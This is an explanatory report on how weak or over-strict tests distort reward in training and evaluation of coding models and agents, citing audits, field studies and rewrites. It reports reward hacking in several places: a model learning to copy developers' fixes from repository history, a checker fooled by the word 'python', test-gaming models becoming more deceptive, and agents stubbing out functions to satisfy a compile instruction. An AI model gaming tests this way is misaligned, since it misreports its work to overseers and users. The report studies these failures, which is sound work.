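Training reinforces the false pass as strongly as the correct program above it, and penalizes the false rejection as much as the five bad programs. Two programs would also pass if the tests were accurate, so a developer who watches only the average reward won't notice the errors. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

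Random errors partly cancel out over many updates. If a suite accepts wrong programs at a rate $f$ and rejects correct ones at a rate $r$, a correct program earns $1-r$ on average and a wrong one earns $f$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - r - f$$

With $f$ at 0.1 and $r$ at 0.05, $J$ is 0.85, so the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. When $J$ is zero, the reward is unrelated to correctness, and when it is below zero, wrong programs get higher rewards on average than correct ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) applies this measure to incomplete unit tests. In coding experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, a model scored 20.8 after training with correct rewards. After training with $J$ at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes.

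*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also flipped test results at random and reached the conclusion in its title. But it drew new errors each time the model was given a task, and it acknowledges that this doesn't represent persistent blind spots. A test suite that doesn't include a clock change, for example, misses the same bugs every time.

### How training amplifies a shortcut

Suppose a model takes some shortcut in 1% of its attempts, and the shortcut always passes the tests. The other 99% are ordinary attempts, of which 30% pass. If each round of training makes the model imitate its passing programs, the odds of the shortcut grow by a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, every round. With $s_n$ as the shortcut's share after $n$ rounds,

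$$\frac{s_n}{1-s_n} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\left(\frac{1}{0.3}\right)^n$$

| Rounds of training | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that use the shortcut | 1% | 10% | 55% | 93% | 99% |

Someone who drew one program from the original model would probably not see the shortcut. A training run draws thousands, including some that use the shortcut, and rewards those each time. The calculation exaggerates how quickly the shortcut gains, because ordinary attempts would also improve. If 90% of ordinary attempts passed, the factor would be only 1.1. The shortcut therefore gains most on hard tasks, where few other programs pass.

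Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which a model was trained on arithmetic problems with a checker that accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python". The model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. When a trigger like this worked only half the time, the model didn't adopt it, presumably because ordinary answers received more reward.

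*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned a shortcut while training in a real coding environment. The training copies of the projects included their later history, which contained the developers' fix for each issue. The model looked into that history in about 5% of its attempts at step 10 and in 99% by step 200. Stronger tests would not have helped, because a copied fix is usually correct. The researchers deleted the later history from the environment. They point out that isolating the environment can correct an inflated benchmark score, but a model that has learned to look up fixes needs retraining.

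Loose tests don't always do this much damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) looks at natural false passes, which are wrong programs that pass the tests but read like ordinary attempts at the task. In an experiment with such programs that Gupta and Joshi review, loose tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left held-out accuracy almost unchanged. Developers would overestimate the model's progress, but the model would be little or no worse.

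Rewarding a model for gaming tests may also affect its behavior outside coding. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that had learned to game programming tests during training were more likely to deceive and to sabotage work in other settings.

### Arctic-SWE's audit of training tests

Liu and colleagues, from the data company Snowflake and three American universities, also audited the tests. They took 21,099 tasks from three public training sets, each with an issue, a test suite and the developers' fix. In 17,861 of them, the suite failed on the old code and passed on the fixed code, the check such datasets normally apply. This check runs the tests on only two versions of the program, so it can't show whether they would pass or fail any other patch.

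To find out, the researchers gave each task to an agent based on the model Qwen3.8-27B, along with the developers' fix. The agent wrote two kinds of patch and ran them through the same scoring software that sets the reward in training:

- plausible but wrong patches, of the kind a solver might write from the issue alone. If one gets full reward, the suite is too loose.
- correct patches that work differently from the developers' fix. If one gets no reward, the suite is too strict.

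The agent judged 30.0% of the suites too loose and 17.6% too strict. One loose suite belonged to Pillow, an image library, where inverting a black-and-white image caused an error. The only test that decided the reward called the function without checking the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged received full reward. One strict suite concerned a command-line tool whose help text left out an option. A patch added the option to the printed text but received no reward because the test also required the function to return the text.

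The 30.0% is a lower bound because it counts only the test suites that a wrong patch was found to pass, and others may be loose too. The count also leaves out 307 tasks with loose tests that the agent had already rejected because the developers' fix was inadequate. Including them would raise the share to 31.7%.

All of this assumes that the patches the agent labelled wrong really were wrong. The test results are facts, but those labels are the model's judgement. When the researchers later asked the same model to strengthen the 5,351 loose suites, it reclassified 281 of them as not weak.

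### Training on the same tasks with stronger tests

The agent strengthened 4,909 of the loose suites, typically by adding a few tests or tightening existing ones. Every new check had to follow from the issue or from the project's established public behaviour, and the developers' fix still had to pass. The last condition matters because models often write faulty tests when they try to repair a suite. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected the reference patch.

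Liu and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original test suites and one with the strengthened suites. They evaluated both on 483 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where the model had scored 47.4% before this training.

| | Original tests | Strengthened tests |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | 55.5% at best, up to step 350 | 59.1% at step 200 |
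| Training tasks mastered by step 250 | 40.9% | 29.0% |

The model trained with stronger tests scored higher at every step where the researchers compared the two. It passed all eight attempts on fewer training tasks, but the other model probably hadn't mastered some of the tasks it passed eight times. The training software stops using a task once all eight attempts pass, so with weak tests it can drop a bug that the model still can't fix.

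Even training on the loose tests raised the model's score by about eight points. The 3.6-point difference between the two models may be less certain than it looks, because most of the paper's comparisons rest on a single training run. SWE-bench Verified also has faulty tests. The experiment doesn't show which wrong habits the original tests had rewarded, and the researchers directly checked only 20 tasks to see whether the stronger suites reject a known shortcut.

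A second comparison used 7,500 tasks that had passed the audit and 7,500 tasks, most of which had failed it. The model trained on the tasks that passed again scored higher throughout, and this time it also mastered more of its tasks, 35.3% against 23.8%. Strict tests and vague issues probably made many of the rejected tasks impossible to solve reliably.

### When models write both the solutions and the tests

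Arctic-SWE's tasks came with developer-written fixes. Much training data has no such reference, because models write the problems, the solutions and the tests. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of data at the AI company Cohere in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the material, and the researchers used the tests to select 70,000 solutions for each experiment. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these solutions and a fixed set of other data, and averaged the results of three runs.

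More demanding tests produced better models. The trained model's average score rose by three points when the test writer also saw a candidate solution and had to target edge cases. It rose by another point when the test writer had to produce tests that at least one of several solutions would fail.

Adding more tests of the same kind worked only up to a point. Requiring a solution to pass two tests instead of one raised the score by three points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. The stricter filters had removed more of the hard problems. To use invented numbers, suppose each test wrongly rejects a correct solution 10% of the time on easy problems and 30% on hard ones, independently of the others. With four tests, the shares of correct solutions that survive are

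$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7^4 \approx 0.24$$

so the surviving solutions are mostly for easy problems. That has a cost, because in another experiment a training set with more hard problems beat one with more easy problems by six points, even though its solutions had to pass only 60% of their tests.

In most programming languages, the best models were trained on solutions that had passed at least 60% to 80% of their tests. The benefit of accepting solutions that failed some tests depended on having good tests. On one difficult benchmark, lowering the threshold to 70% raised the score by one point with tests aimed at edge cases but cut it by half a point with the simplest tests.

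Gureja and colleagues also had human programmers review 300 solutions and their tests. Only 21% of the test suites were both correct and complete, and another 53.6% were correct but incomplete. Of the solutions that had failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. Some of those solutions may still be wrong, since people's tests miss faults too. But the results of the model's tests and the experts' tests matched little more often than by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.07 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

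Correctness still matters. For 41,000 examples, the researchers trained one model on solutions that passed their tests and another on solutions to the same problems that failed. The first model scored three points higher. The gap is modest given that the failing solutions passed only 5% of their tests on average, so a model can evidently learn a good deal from wrong code. The study did not cover reinforcement learning, where the effect of a false pass can also grow from one round to the next.

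### Generating better tests for training

Two projects from 2025 aimed to provide better tests for training on programming contest problems. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write programs that generate test inputs, including some designed to make slow or careless solutions fail. The expected outputs came from human-written solutions, and the researchers kept a set of tests only if two of these solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. The resulting dataset, HardTests, covers 26,600 problems.

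The paper compared its tests' verdicts with the official contest verdicts for programs written by a small Qwen model and by GPT-4o. TACO and CodeContests are earlier test collections. The figures are averages over four difficulty levels.

| Tests | Qwen: wrong among passing programs | Qwen: correct programs rejected | GPT-4o: wrong among passing programs | GPT-4o: correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
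| TACO | 39% | 21% | 12% | 25% |
| CodeContests | 48% | 14% | 15% | 11% |
| HardTests | 21% | 8% | 7% | 4% |

HardTests reduces both kinds of error, but the share of passing programs that are wrong is still higher for the weaker model, as the formula predicts. On the hardest problems, 44% of Qwen's passing programs were wrong.

*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar collection of 27,965 problems, built at the video company Kuaishou, which keeps a test input only if two known solutions give the same output. The paper reports that the collection's tests accept 12.2% of wrong programs and reject 8.6% of correct ones. These rates are hard to interpret because the paper counts a program as correct only if it passes every available test, including the new ones, so the new tests should reject no correct programs.

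Both groups trained Qwen3-4B with their own tests as the reward and compared the result with training on TACO's tests. They scored the models on different selections of LiveCodeBench problems, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

| Measure | Untrained | TACO tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardTests, one try | 38.5% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| HardTests, at least one of ten tries correct | 56.2% | 57.1% | 64.8% |
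| Klear-CodeTest, one try | 54.1% | 57.3% | 59.1% |

The evaluation had only 105 problems. With one try at each, the model trained with HardTests solved about one more than the untrained model. With ten tries it solved about nine more, which is more convincing. Fu and colleagues selected the training problems separately for each set of tests, so their two trained models may not have trained on the same problems.

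He and colleagues got a less encouraging result with rejection sampling. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 of its own solutions, and its one-try score fell from 38.5% to 36.0% even when every solution had passed the tests. The score fell to 34.0% when every solution had failed, and to 32.8% when they picked solutions at random. Training on passing solutions did raise the model's ten-try score, from 56.2% to 60.0%.

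Contest problems suit this work because they have precise rules and usually come with solutions that an official judge has accepted. Even so, He and colleagues had to leave out about a third of the problems they collected because those had no known solution.

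## What reviewers, stricter tests and field data say about code that passes

HardTests and Klear-CodeTest assume that a contest solution is correct if an official judge accepted it. Some of those solutions are wrong, because contest tests have gaps too. Among programs that pass their tests, the share later found unacceptable ranges from about 3% to nearly half, depending on who wrote the code, who checked it and what counted as wrong.

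### Faulty programs that contest judges accepted

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, looked for faulty programs that AtCoder, a programming contest site, had accepted. They took 106 problems and up to 200 accepted human-written programs for each, 20,375 programs in all. For each problem, a coding agent read the problem statement and one accepted solution, then wrote inputs designed to break wrong programs. It did not see the official tests or the programs being checked.

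The researchers took the expected outputs from eight accepted solutions, and discarded any input that broke the problem's rules. With Codex as the agent, 736 accepted programs looked faulty at first. The researchers then removed three groups:

- 7 did not fail in the same way on a rerun.
- 125 gave the output that most of a larger sample of 80 accepted programs gave, so the expected output was probably the mistake. All but two of these came from one problem.
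- 15 differed from the expected output only by rounding.

That left 589 faulty programs, or 2.9% of the sample. Without the larger vote, bad expected outputs for one problem would have inflated the count by about a fifth. A vote can also hide faults that most contestants share. Four more agents raised the total to 906, or 4.4%. A human check of 203 of these findings overturned none.

The agents' tests were no stronger overall than the official ones. Among programs that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 93.6% in a rerun, while the agents' suites caught between 91.9% and 93.2%. Codex's tests missed 1,136 wrong programs that the official tests caught. A second suite of similar strength can still expose hundreds of faults, because it doesn't miss all the same ones as the first.

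### Stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied stricter tests to patches written by the 30 agents that led the public SWE-bench Verified ranking at the end of 2025. Of the 11,041 patches that had passed the benchmark's own tests, the stricter tests rejected 2,184, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which put it in fifth place.

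Under the stricter tests, that agent's passes fell from 394 tasks to 311, so the error share among its passing patches was 83 out of 394, or 21%. If the 106 patches that failed the original tests were all wrong, the agent wrote 189 wrong patches and 83 of them passed the original tests, a false-pass rate of 44%. Both figures assume that the stricter tests' results were correct.

GPT-5 wrote those tests in two stages. In the first, it read the issue and the developers' patch and tests, then wrote more tests. It loosened any that required details specific to the developers' patch, and added tests for nearby lines that no test had run. In the second stage, it wrote mutants of the developers' patch that still passed the original tests, and three models voted on whether each mutant behaved like the patch. GPT-5 then added tests to catch mutants that behaved differently but passed the new tests,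 and loosened any test that rejected a mutant that behaved the same.

| Tests in use | Tasks where a passing patch now fails | Average fall in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| First batch of new tests | 190 | 10.34 points |
| Plus tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.30 points |
| Plus tests aimed at mutants | 251 | 14.56 points |

Running more of the code added little, as coverage studies would suggest. The mutants helped more because they exposed tests that ran the right line but checked too little.

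One task was to change how Django passes a database password to the PostgreSQL client. The new method accepts only text, so the developers' patch converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so twenty-five patches that left out the conversion passed. These patches would fail for a site whose settings give the password as a number.

Two of the researchers read 100 of the rejected patches. They judged that 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete, handling the main case but missing others. Most of the rest had the wrong data type or mishandled a boundary value.

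Before calculating the 19.78%, Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand and corrected those tied to the developers' patch in 53 of the 500 tasks. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but that figure is a share of tasks, and the share of correct patches that the final tests reject is unknown.

The 53 repaired tasks are about a tenth of all the tasks but produced 501 of the 2,184 rejections, or 23%. These tasks may be easy to get subtly wrong, or some of the repaired tests may still be too strict. Even if all 501 rejected patches were correct, the other 1,683 rejections would still come to 15.2% of the passing patches.

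The share of patches rejected also depends on how thoroughly they are checked. An earlier project, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%. Another, SWE-Proof, rejected 26.8% of the passing patches it examined. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GLM-4.7 on 50 tasks, the new tests rejected patches in 31 tasks with either model, but the average score fell by 15.9 points with GLM-4.7, compared with 19.4 with GPT-5.

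SWE-bench Pro is harder for agents, but its tests seem no stricter. On 150 of its tasks, the new tests lowered scores by an average of 16.46 points. (The researchers drew these only from tasks that some agent had passed, so the fall across the whole benchmark would be smaller.)

### Patches that maintainers would merge

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, may refuse a patch even if it behaves correctly. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches and failed the other 31, which METR used to look for false rejections.

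The reviewers either accepted a patch or requested changes, without being told whether a person or a model had written it. Reviewers differ in what they accept, so METR also submitted 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The reviewers accepted only about 68% of those. METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. On this scale, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

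These figures show roughly how many passing patches the reviewers accepted. The five models made 475 attempts at the 95 tasks, and 265 attempts (55.8%) passed. A merge rate 34.9 points lower is about 21%, or 99 patches. After the adjustment, the share of passing patches that meet the maintainers' standard is

$$\frac{99/265}{0.68} \approx 0.55$$

and the other 45% would not get in, which METR rounds to about half.

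The adjustment is rather uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. The 95% interval around the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, so the 55% could be anywhere from 47% to 69%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The reviewers may also have recognised some of the old human patches, which would raise the baseline and make the models look worse.

Many of the rejected patches worked. The reviewers gave one main reason for each rejection:

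- Core functionality: the patch doesn't fix the issue, or has bugs.
- Breaks other code: the patch fixes the issue but damages something else in the project.
- Code quality: the patch is too long, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

The mix of problems changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but reviewers also found more passing patches that didn't work. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests now passed and had only quality problems, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on quality than the Anthropic models. The 45% includes patches that behave correctly but that a maintainer would want rewritten, so it is not an error share in the sense used for SWE-ABS.

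METR also tried a more lenient measure, which counted a patch if the reviewer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The models' scores were again roughly half their test scores.

Merge rates also seemed to rise more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5), but the evidence is weak. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). For scikit-learn alone, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

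Each model in the study also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch in response to reviewers' comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. However, the reviewers ignored whether a patch came with proper tests, which favoured the models. They also had no automated checks to consult, though METR told them that the patches had passed tests.

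False rejections were rare in this sample. The 31 failed patches covered 27 issues, and a maintainer would have accepted a rejected patch for only one of those issues. OpenAI's audits found many more over-strict tests, but they examined tasks that a strong model kept failing. With only 27 issues, METR's result is also compatible with a false-rejection rate as high as 18%.

The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and no one appears to have repeated the study directly with 2026 models. The closest evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers from 36 projects helped build its grading criteria. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest subset. Because that score covers only deliberately hard tasks, it doesn't show whether maintainers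 would accept more of newer models' patches for ordinary issues.

Maintainers can also accept patches that don't work as claimed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' patches meant to make programs faster. Of 30 merged patches, 18 met the study's standard for a real improvement on the main workload, while nine showed no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests added with the patch also passed on the old, slow code, so a reviewer could not have used them to check whether the patch worked.

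### Working code with security holes

Security faults are especially easy to miss with tests drawn from normal use. Suppose one request in ten million contains text that a faulty program would run as a command. A tester who samples 10,000 real requests has a 99.9% chance of seeing no such request. An attacker can send one deliberately on the first try, so a low failure rate in ordinary use gives no protection against attacks.

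In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) searched for such faults in code from seven agent systems. They chose 150 Python tasks with known security risks, such as repairing a published vulnerability, and obtained 1,030 usable runs. They flagged a result for review if it passed the available functional checks but a security scanner reported a serious problem. They also flagged results that scored high on a formula that adds points for risky patterns, such as user input in the same patch as an operation that runs commands. A researcher read each flagged result, and a second person checked some of them.

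The review confirmed 170 insecure results, or 16.5% of all runs. The share must be at least that high among code that passed the functional checks, since some runs failed them.

| What the agent did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a necessary protection | 82 | 48.2% |
| Added a new vulnerability | 52 | 30.6% |
| Added a protection that wasn't enough | 36 | 21.2% |

In one case, a program built a shell command from a user's input. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but still passed the input to the shell. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. Some of the systems assign a second agent to review the code, but those reviewers did not stop the confirmed failures either.

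These figures shouldn't be applied to coding agents in general. All seven systems ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and sharing a model may also explain why they produced similar insecure code. The tasks all involved security, which gives an agent more chances to make this kind of mistake. Bai and colleagues scanned and read the code but didn't try to attack it, so the 16.5% is the share of runs with a likely vulnerability, not the share that an attacker could exploit.

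Chong and colleagues took C code that three older or smaller models had written and ran a static analyser (a tool that examines code without running it) on the code that compiled. It reported 9 to 18 places per model where the program might read from an empty memory reference and crash. They ran the analyser before the project's tests, so these counts also include code that the tests would have rejected.

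### What happened at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) did not find the surge in corrections that companies using agents heavily might expect if a fifth of passing patches are wrong. The detailed study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

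By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI tools account for only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they began using AI, adjusted for company-wide changes, and estimated that the tools multiplied output by about 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

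The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The evidence is weaker than it may sound. A steady share of a growing total still means more reverts, and the estimated number per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, faster than new features at 2.1-fold. The researchers had no records showing whether those fixes corrected old faults or new ones. They also note that their measures miss unreverted defects, incidents and long-term maintenance problems.

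Review changed much more than the revert figures did.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. If people examined the code less closely, they could find fewer faults, which would keep reverts down even if the code were getting worse.

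The drop in review may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by another person stayed at around 80% for those with no sign of AI use, and was typically about eight points lower for those with traces of it. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few people with many AI-written pull requests caused most of it.

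### Fixes after a merge

Counting reverts misses many faults, because developers usually correct a fault with a further change. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for those corrections in popular open-source projects. They searched for pull requests labelled as bug fixes that came within 30 days of a merge and changed at least one of the same files. They then used a language model to classify whether each one fixed the earlier change. One of the researchers rechecked a sample and found that 90% of the fixes the model had identified were real.

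Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests from 2025, 4.5% needed such a fix. In the period that also had data on human pull requests, the rates were 3.68% for agents and 2.34% for people. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). About 70% of the fixes to agents' work came from the same agent.

Lighter review may explain some of this difference. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. If a reviewer finds a fault before the merge, the correction doesn't appear in these data. Agents and people may also have worked on different kinds of tasks. The agents were early ones, and only 63 of the 4,505 pull requests came from Claude Code, so the ratio may be different today.

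### More code, but not many more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra code produced with AI tools reaches users. It tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted the tools, and compared them with similar developers from a year earlier. For developers who used every generation of tools up to autonomous agents, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

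Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines output from the stage before with human effort, such as review. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, a low value, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human work. Let $x$ be the amount of code and $h$ the human effort at one stage, both relative to the level before AI. With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, the stage's output is

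$$y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}h^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If the amount of code grows to 2.8 times its old level and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by at most 26%.

Checking code is part of that human work, so weak tests could be one reason for the bottleneck. But the study doesn't separate testing from planning, review or the decision to release. Its only measures of quality are ratings and downloads, and it leaves out software that companies build for their own use. Slow growth in releases therefore doesn't show that the extra code is faulty.

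### Why field data and audits disagree

The audits found problems in a large share of passing code, while the field studies found few corrections. Each was measuring something different.

| Study | Code in the sample | Who or what judged it | What counted as a problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Accepted contest programs by people | Agents' tests and a vote among solutions | Wrong output or a crash on an allowed input | 2.9% with one agent, 4.4% with five |
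| Yu and colleagues | Agents' patches that passed | Tests written by GPT-5 | Failing any added test | 19.8% |
| METR | Models' patches that passed | Four maintainers | A request for changes | Roughly half, after adjustment |
| Bai and colleagues | All runs on security tasks | A scanner, a risk score and a reader | A likely vulnerability in working code | 16.5% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merged agent pull requests | A language model reading later changes | A fix within 30 days | 4.5% |
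| He and colleagues | One company's pull requests | The company's developers | Undoing an earlier change | Share fell slightly |

Auditors search for inputs that break a program, whereas field data contain only the faults that somebody ran into, recognised and corrected. If the hotel had merged its nights function on 1 July 2025, nobody would have received a wrong bill until the following March. A 30-day study of the change would have recorded it as sound. Even in March, a guest who was not charged for a night would be unlikely to report the error.

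The code had also been through different checks. Yu and colleagues tested patches as the agents submitted them, while reviewers had a chance to check the field code, and its author to revise it, before it was merged. Some of the patches that fail a stricter test would never have been merged.

The studies also use different baselines. SWE-ABS treats the developers' patch as correct and measures how often agents fall short of it. He et al. examine whether the company's code got worse compared with the period when people wrote nearly all of it. The AtCoder audit found that people's code can also pass tests while containing faults, so a large error share in an audit is compatible with a steady revert rate in the field.

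None of these field studies includes counts of production incidents, which would come closer to what users experience. To be useful here, the records would need to link each incident to the change that caused it and show whether that change had passed its tests.

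## Rewrites, conformance suites and proofs as stronger checks

Audits such as SWE-ABS can find wrong patches by comparing them with a finished fix. Someone rewriting an existing program also has a finished version to compare with, unlike someone writing new code. Running the old program once on any input produces an output to check the new one against, and the program often comes with a test suite that its developers have built up over years. Some kinds of software also have a conformance suite, a shared set of test cases that every program of that kind should pass. Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor, have several.

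Trial and error has gone furthest in rewriting existing software. Egashira and colleagues note that agents have rebuilt complex applications with little human help. But a rewrite can rely on an existing test suite and a reference implementation, whereas new software starts with only a description.

A rewrite checked against a reference implementation also inherits that implementation's faults. If the hotel translates its nights function into another language and checks the results against the old version, the translation passes only if it also returns the incorrect 0 for the stay of 29 March.

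### A C compiler by 16 agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler without internet access. In an endless loop, each agent claimed a task by writing a small file, did the work, merged its changes with the other agents' and started again with an empty context. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

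The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most compiler suites, including the "torture tests" for GCC, a widely used free compiler. It can build large programs such as the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL, and a version of the Linux kernel that boots on three families of processor.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He writes that the checker must be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem. The conformance suites alone were not enough. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had written a compiler that passed large suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

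Each agent could work on a different failure in the test suites, because a suite has hundreds of separate tests. The agents couldn't divide the work this way on the Linux kernel, which is one program made from many files. When the kernel fails to run, the failure doesn't show which file the compiler got wrong. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. The test software compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it broke, the software recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again. With one bad file among 1,024, halving the set each time would find it in ten builds. This let each agent work on a different bug in different files.

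Sometimes the kernel broke only when the new compiler had compiled both files of a particular pair, so both halves passed if the two files were in different halves. Finding such pairs took a further search.

Several things still didn't work when Carlini wrote his report:

- One early stage of booting on x86 processors needs code that fits in 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version takes more than 60, so it calls GCC for that stage.
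- The agents' own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a file that runs, were still buggy. Carlini used GCC's versions for his demonstration.
- The compiler builds many projects but not all.
- The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with every optimisation switched off.

A compiler can have the last fault and still pass 99% of its tests, because a test that checks only what a compiled program prints will also pass a slow program. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed, because new features and fixes often broke something that had worked. The compiler that Zhao and colleagues tested, which accepted invalid C programs, was written by the same model and may be a later version of this one.

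Willison (2026) summarises Chris Lattner's review of the code. Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, was generally impressed, and sees manual rewriting and translation as work that AI is taking over.

### Bun's port from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It also installs packages, bundles files and runs tests. Its developers had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had repeatedly caused crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs.

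*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that agents ported Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, is not a neutral source, because Anthropic bought the project in December 2025 and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for the port. But he describes the faults in some detail.

Few projects have such good conditions for a rewrite. Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, so it doesn't depend on the language Bun itself is written in. On Linux it has 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks. The agents could also read the old source, which they translated file by file using a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust patterns.

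Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each change, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but none of the author's reasoning. In one case they caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice.

At one stage, Sumner told the agents to get every part of the program to compile. Some replaced functions that didn't compile with empty ones, which met the instruction as written. He changed the instructions so that reviewers would reject such workarounds, and the agents stopped doing this within hours.

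Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged just over a million lines. The work cost about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

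The inherited suite also rejected an improvement. One test required an error for a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting, presumably because the old parser ran out of memory at that depth. The Rust version needed less memory, so it read the file correctly and failed the test.

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Some of them came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

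| What went wrong | Cause |
|---|---|
| Live reloading of some web pages broke | A necessary step stood inside a debugging check, which Rust leaves out of release builds |
| Some text with an odd number of bytes crashed the program | The Zig version ignored the last byte, and the Rust version stopped with an error |
| Large projects crashed | A placeholder value cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272 |
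| A tool called oxfmt appeared on screen as "oxfmtr" | A formatting marker was processed later than in Zig |

The first fault depended on the kind of build, the second needed an unusual input, and the third depended on the size of the project. The third also exposed an off-by-one index error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

The $3/N$ rule can't give a failure rate from the 60,624 passes, because the tests weren't drawn at random from real use and the agents revised the code until it passed them. The suite also missed bugs long before the port. The Rust version fixes 128 bugs that users can still reproduce in the last Zig version, which had presumably passed much the same tests.

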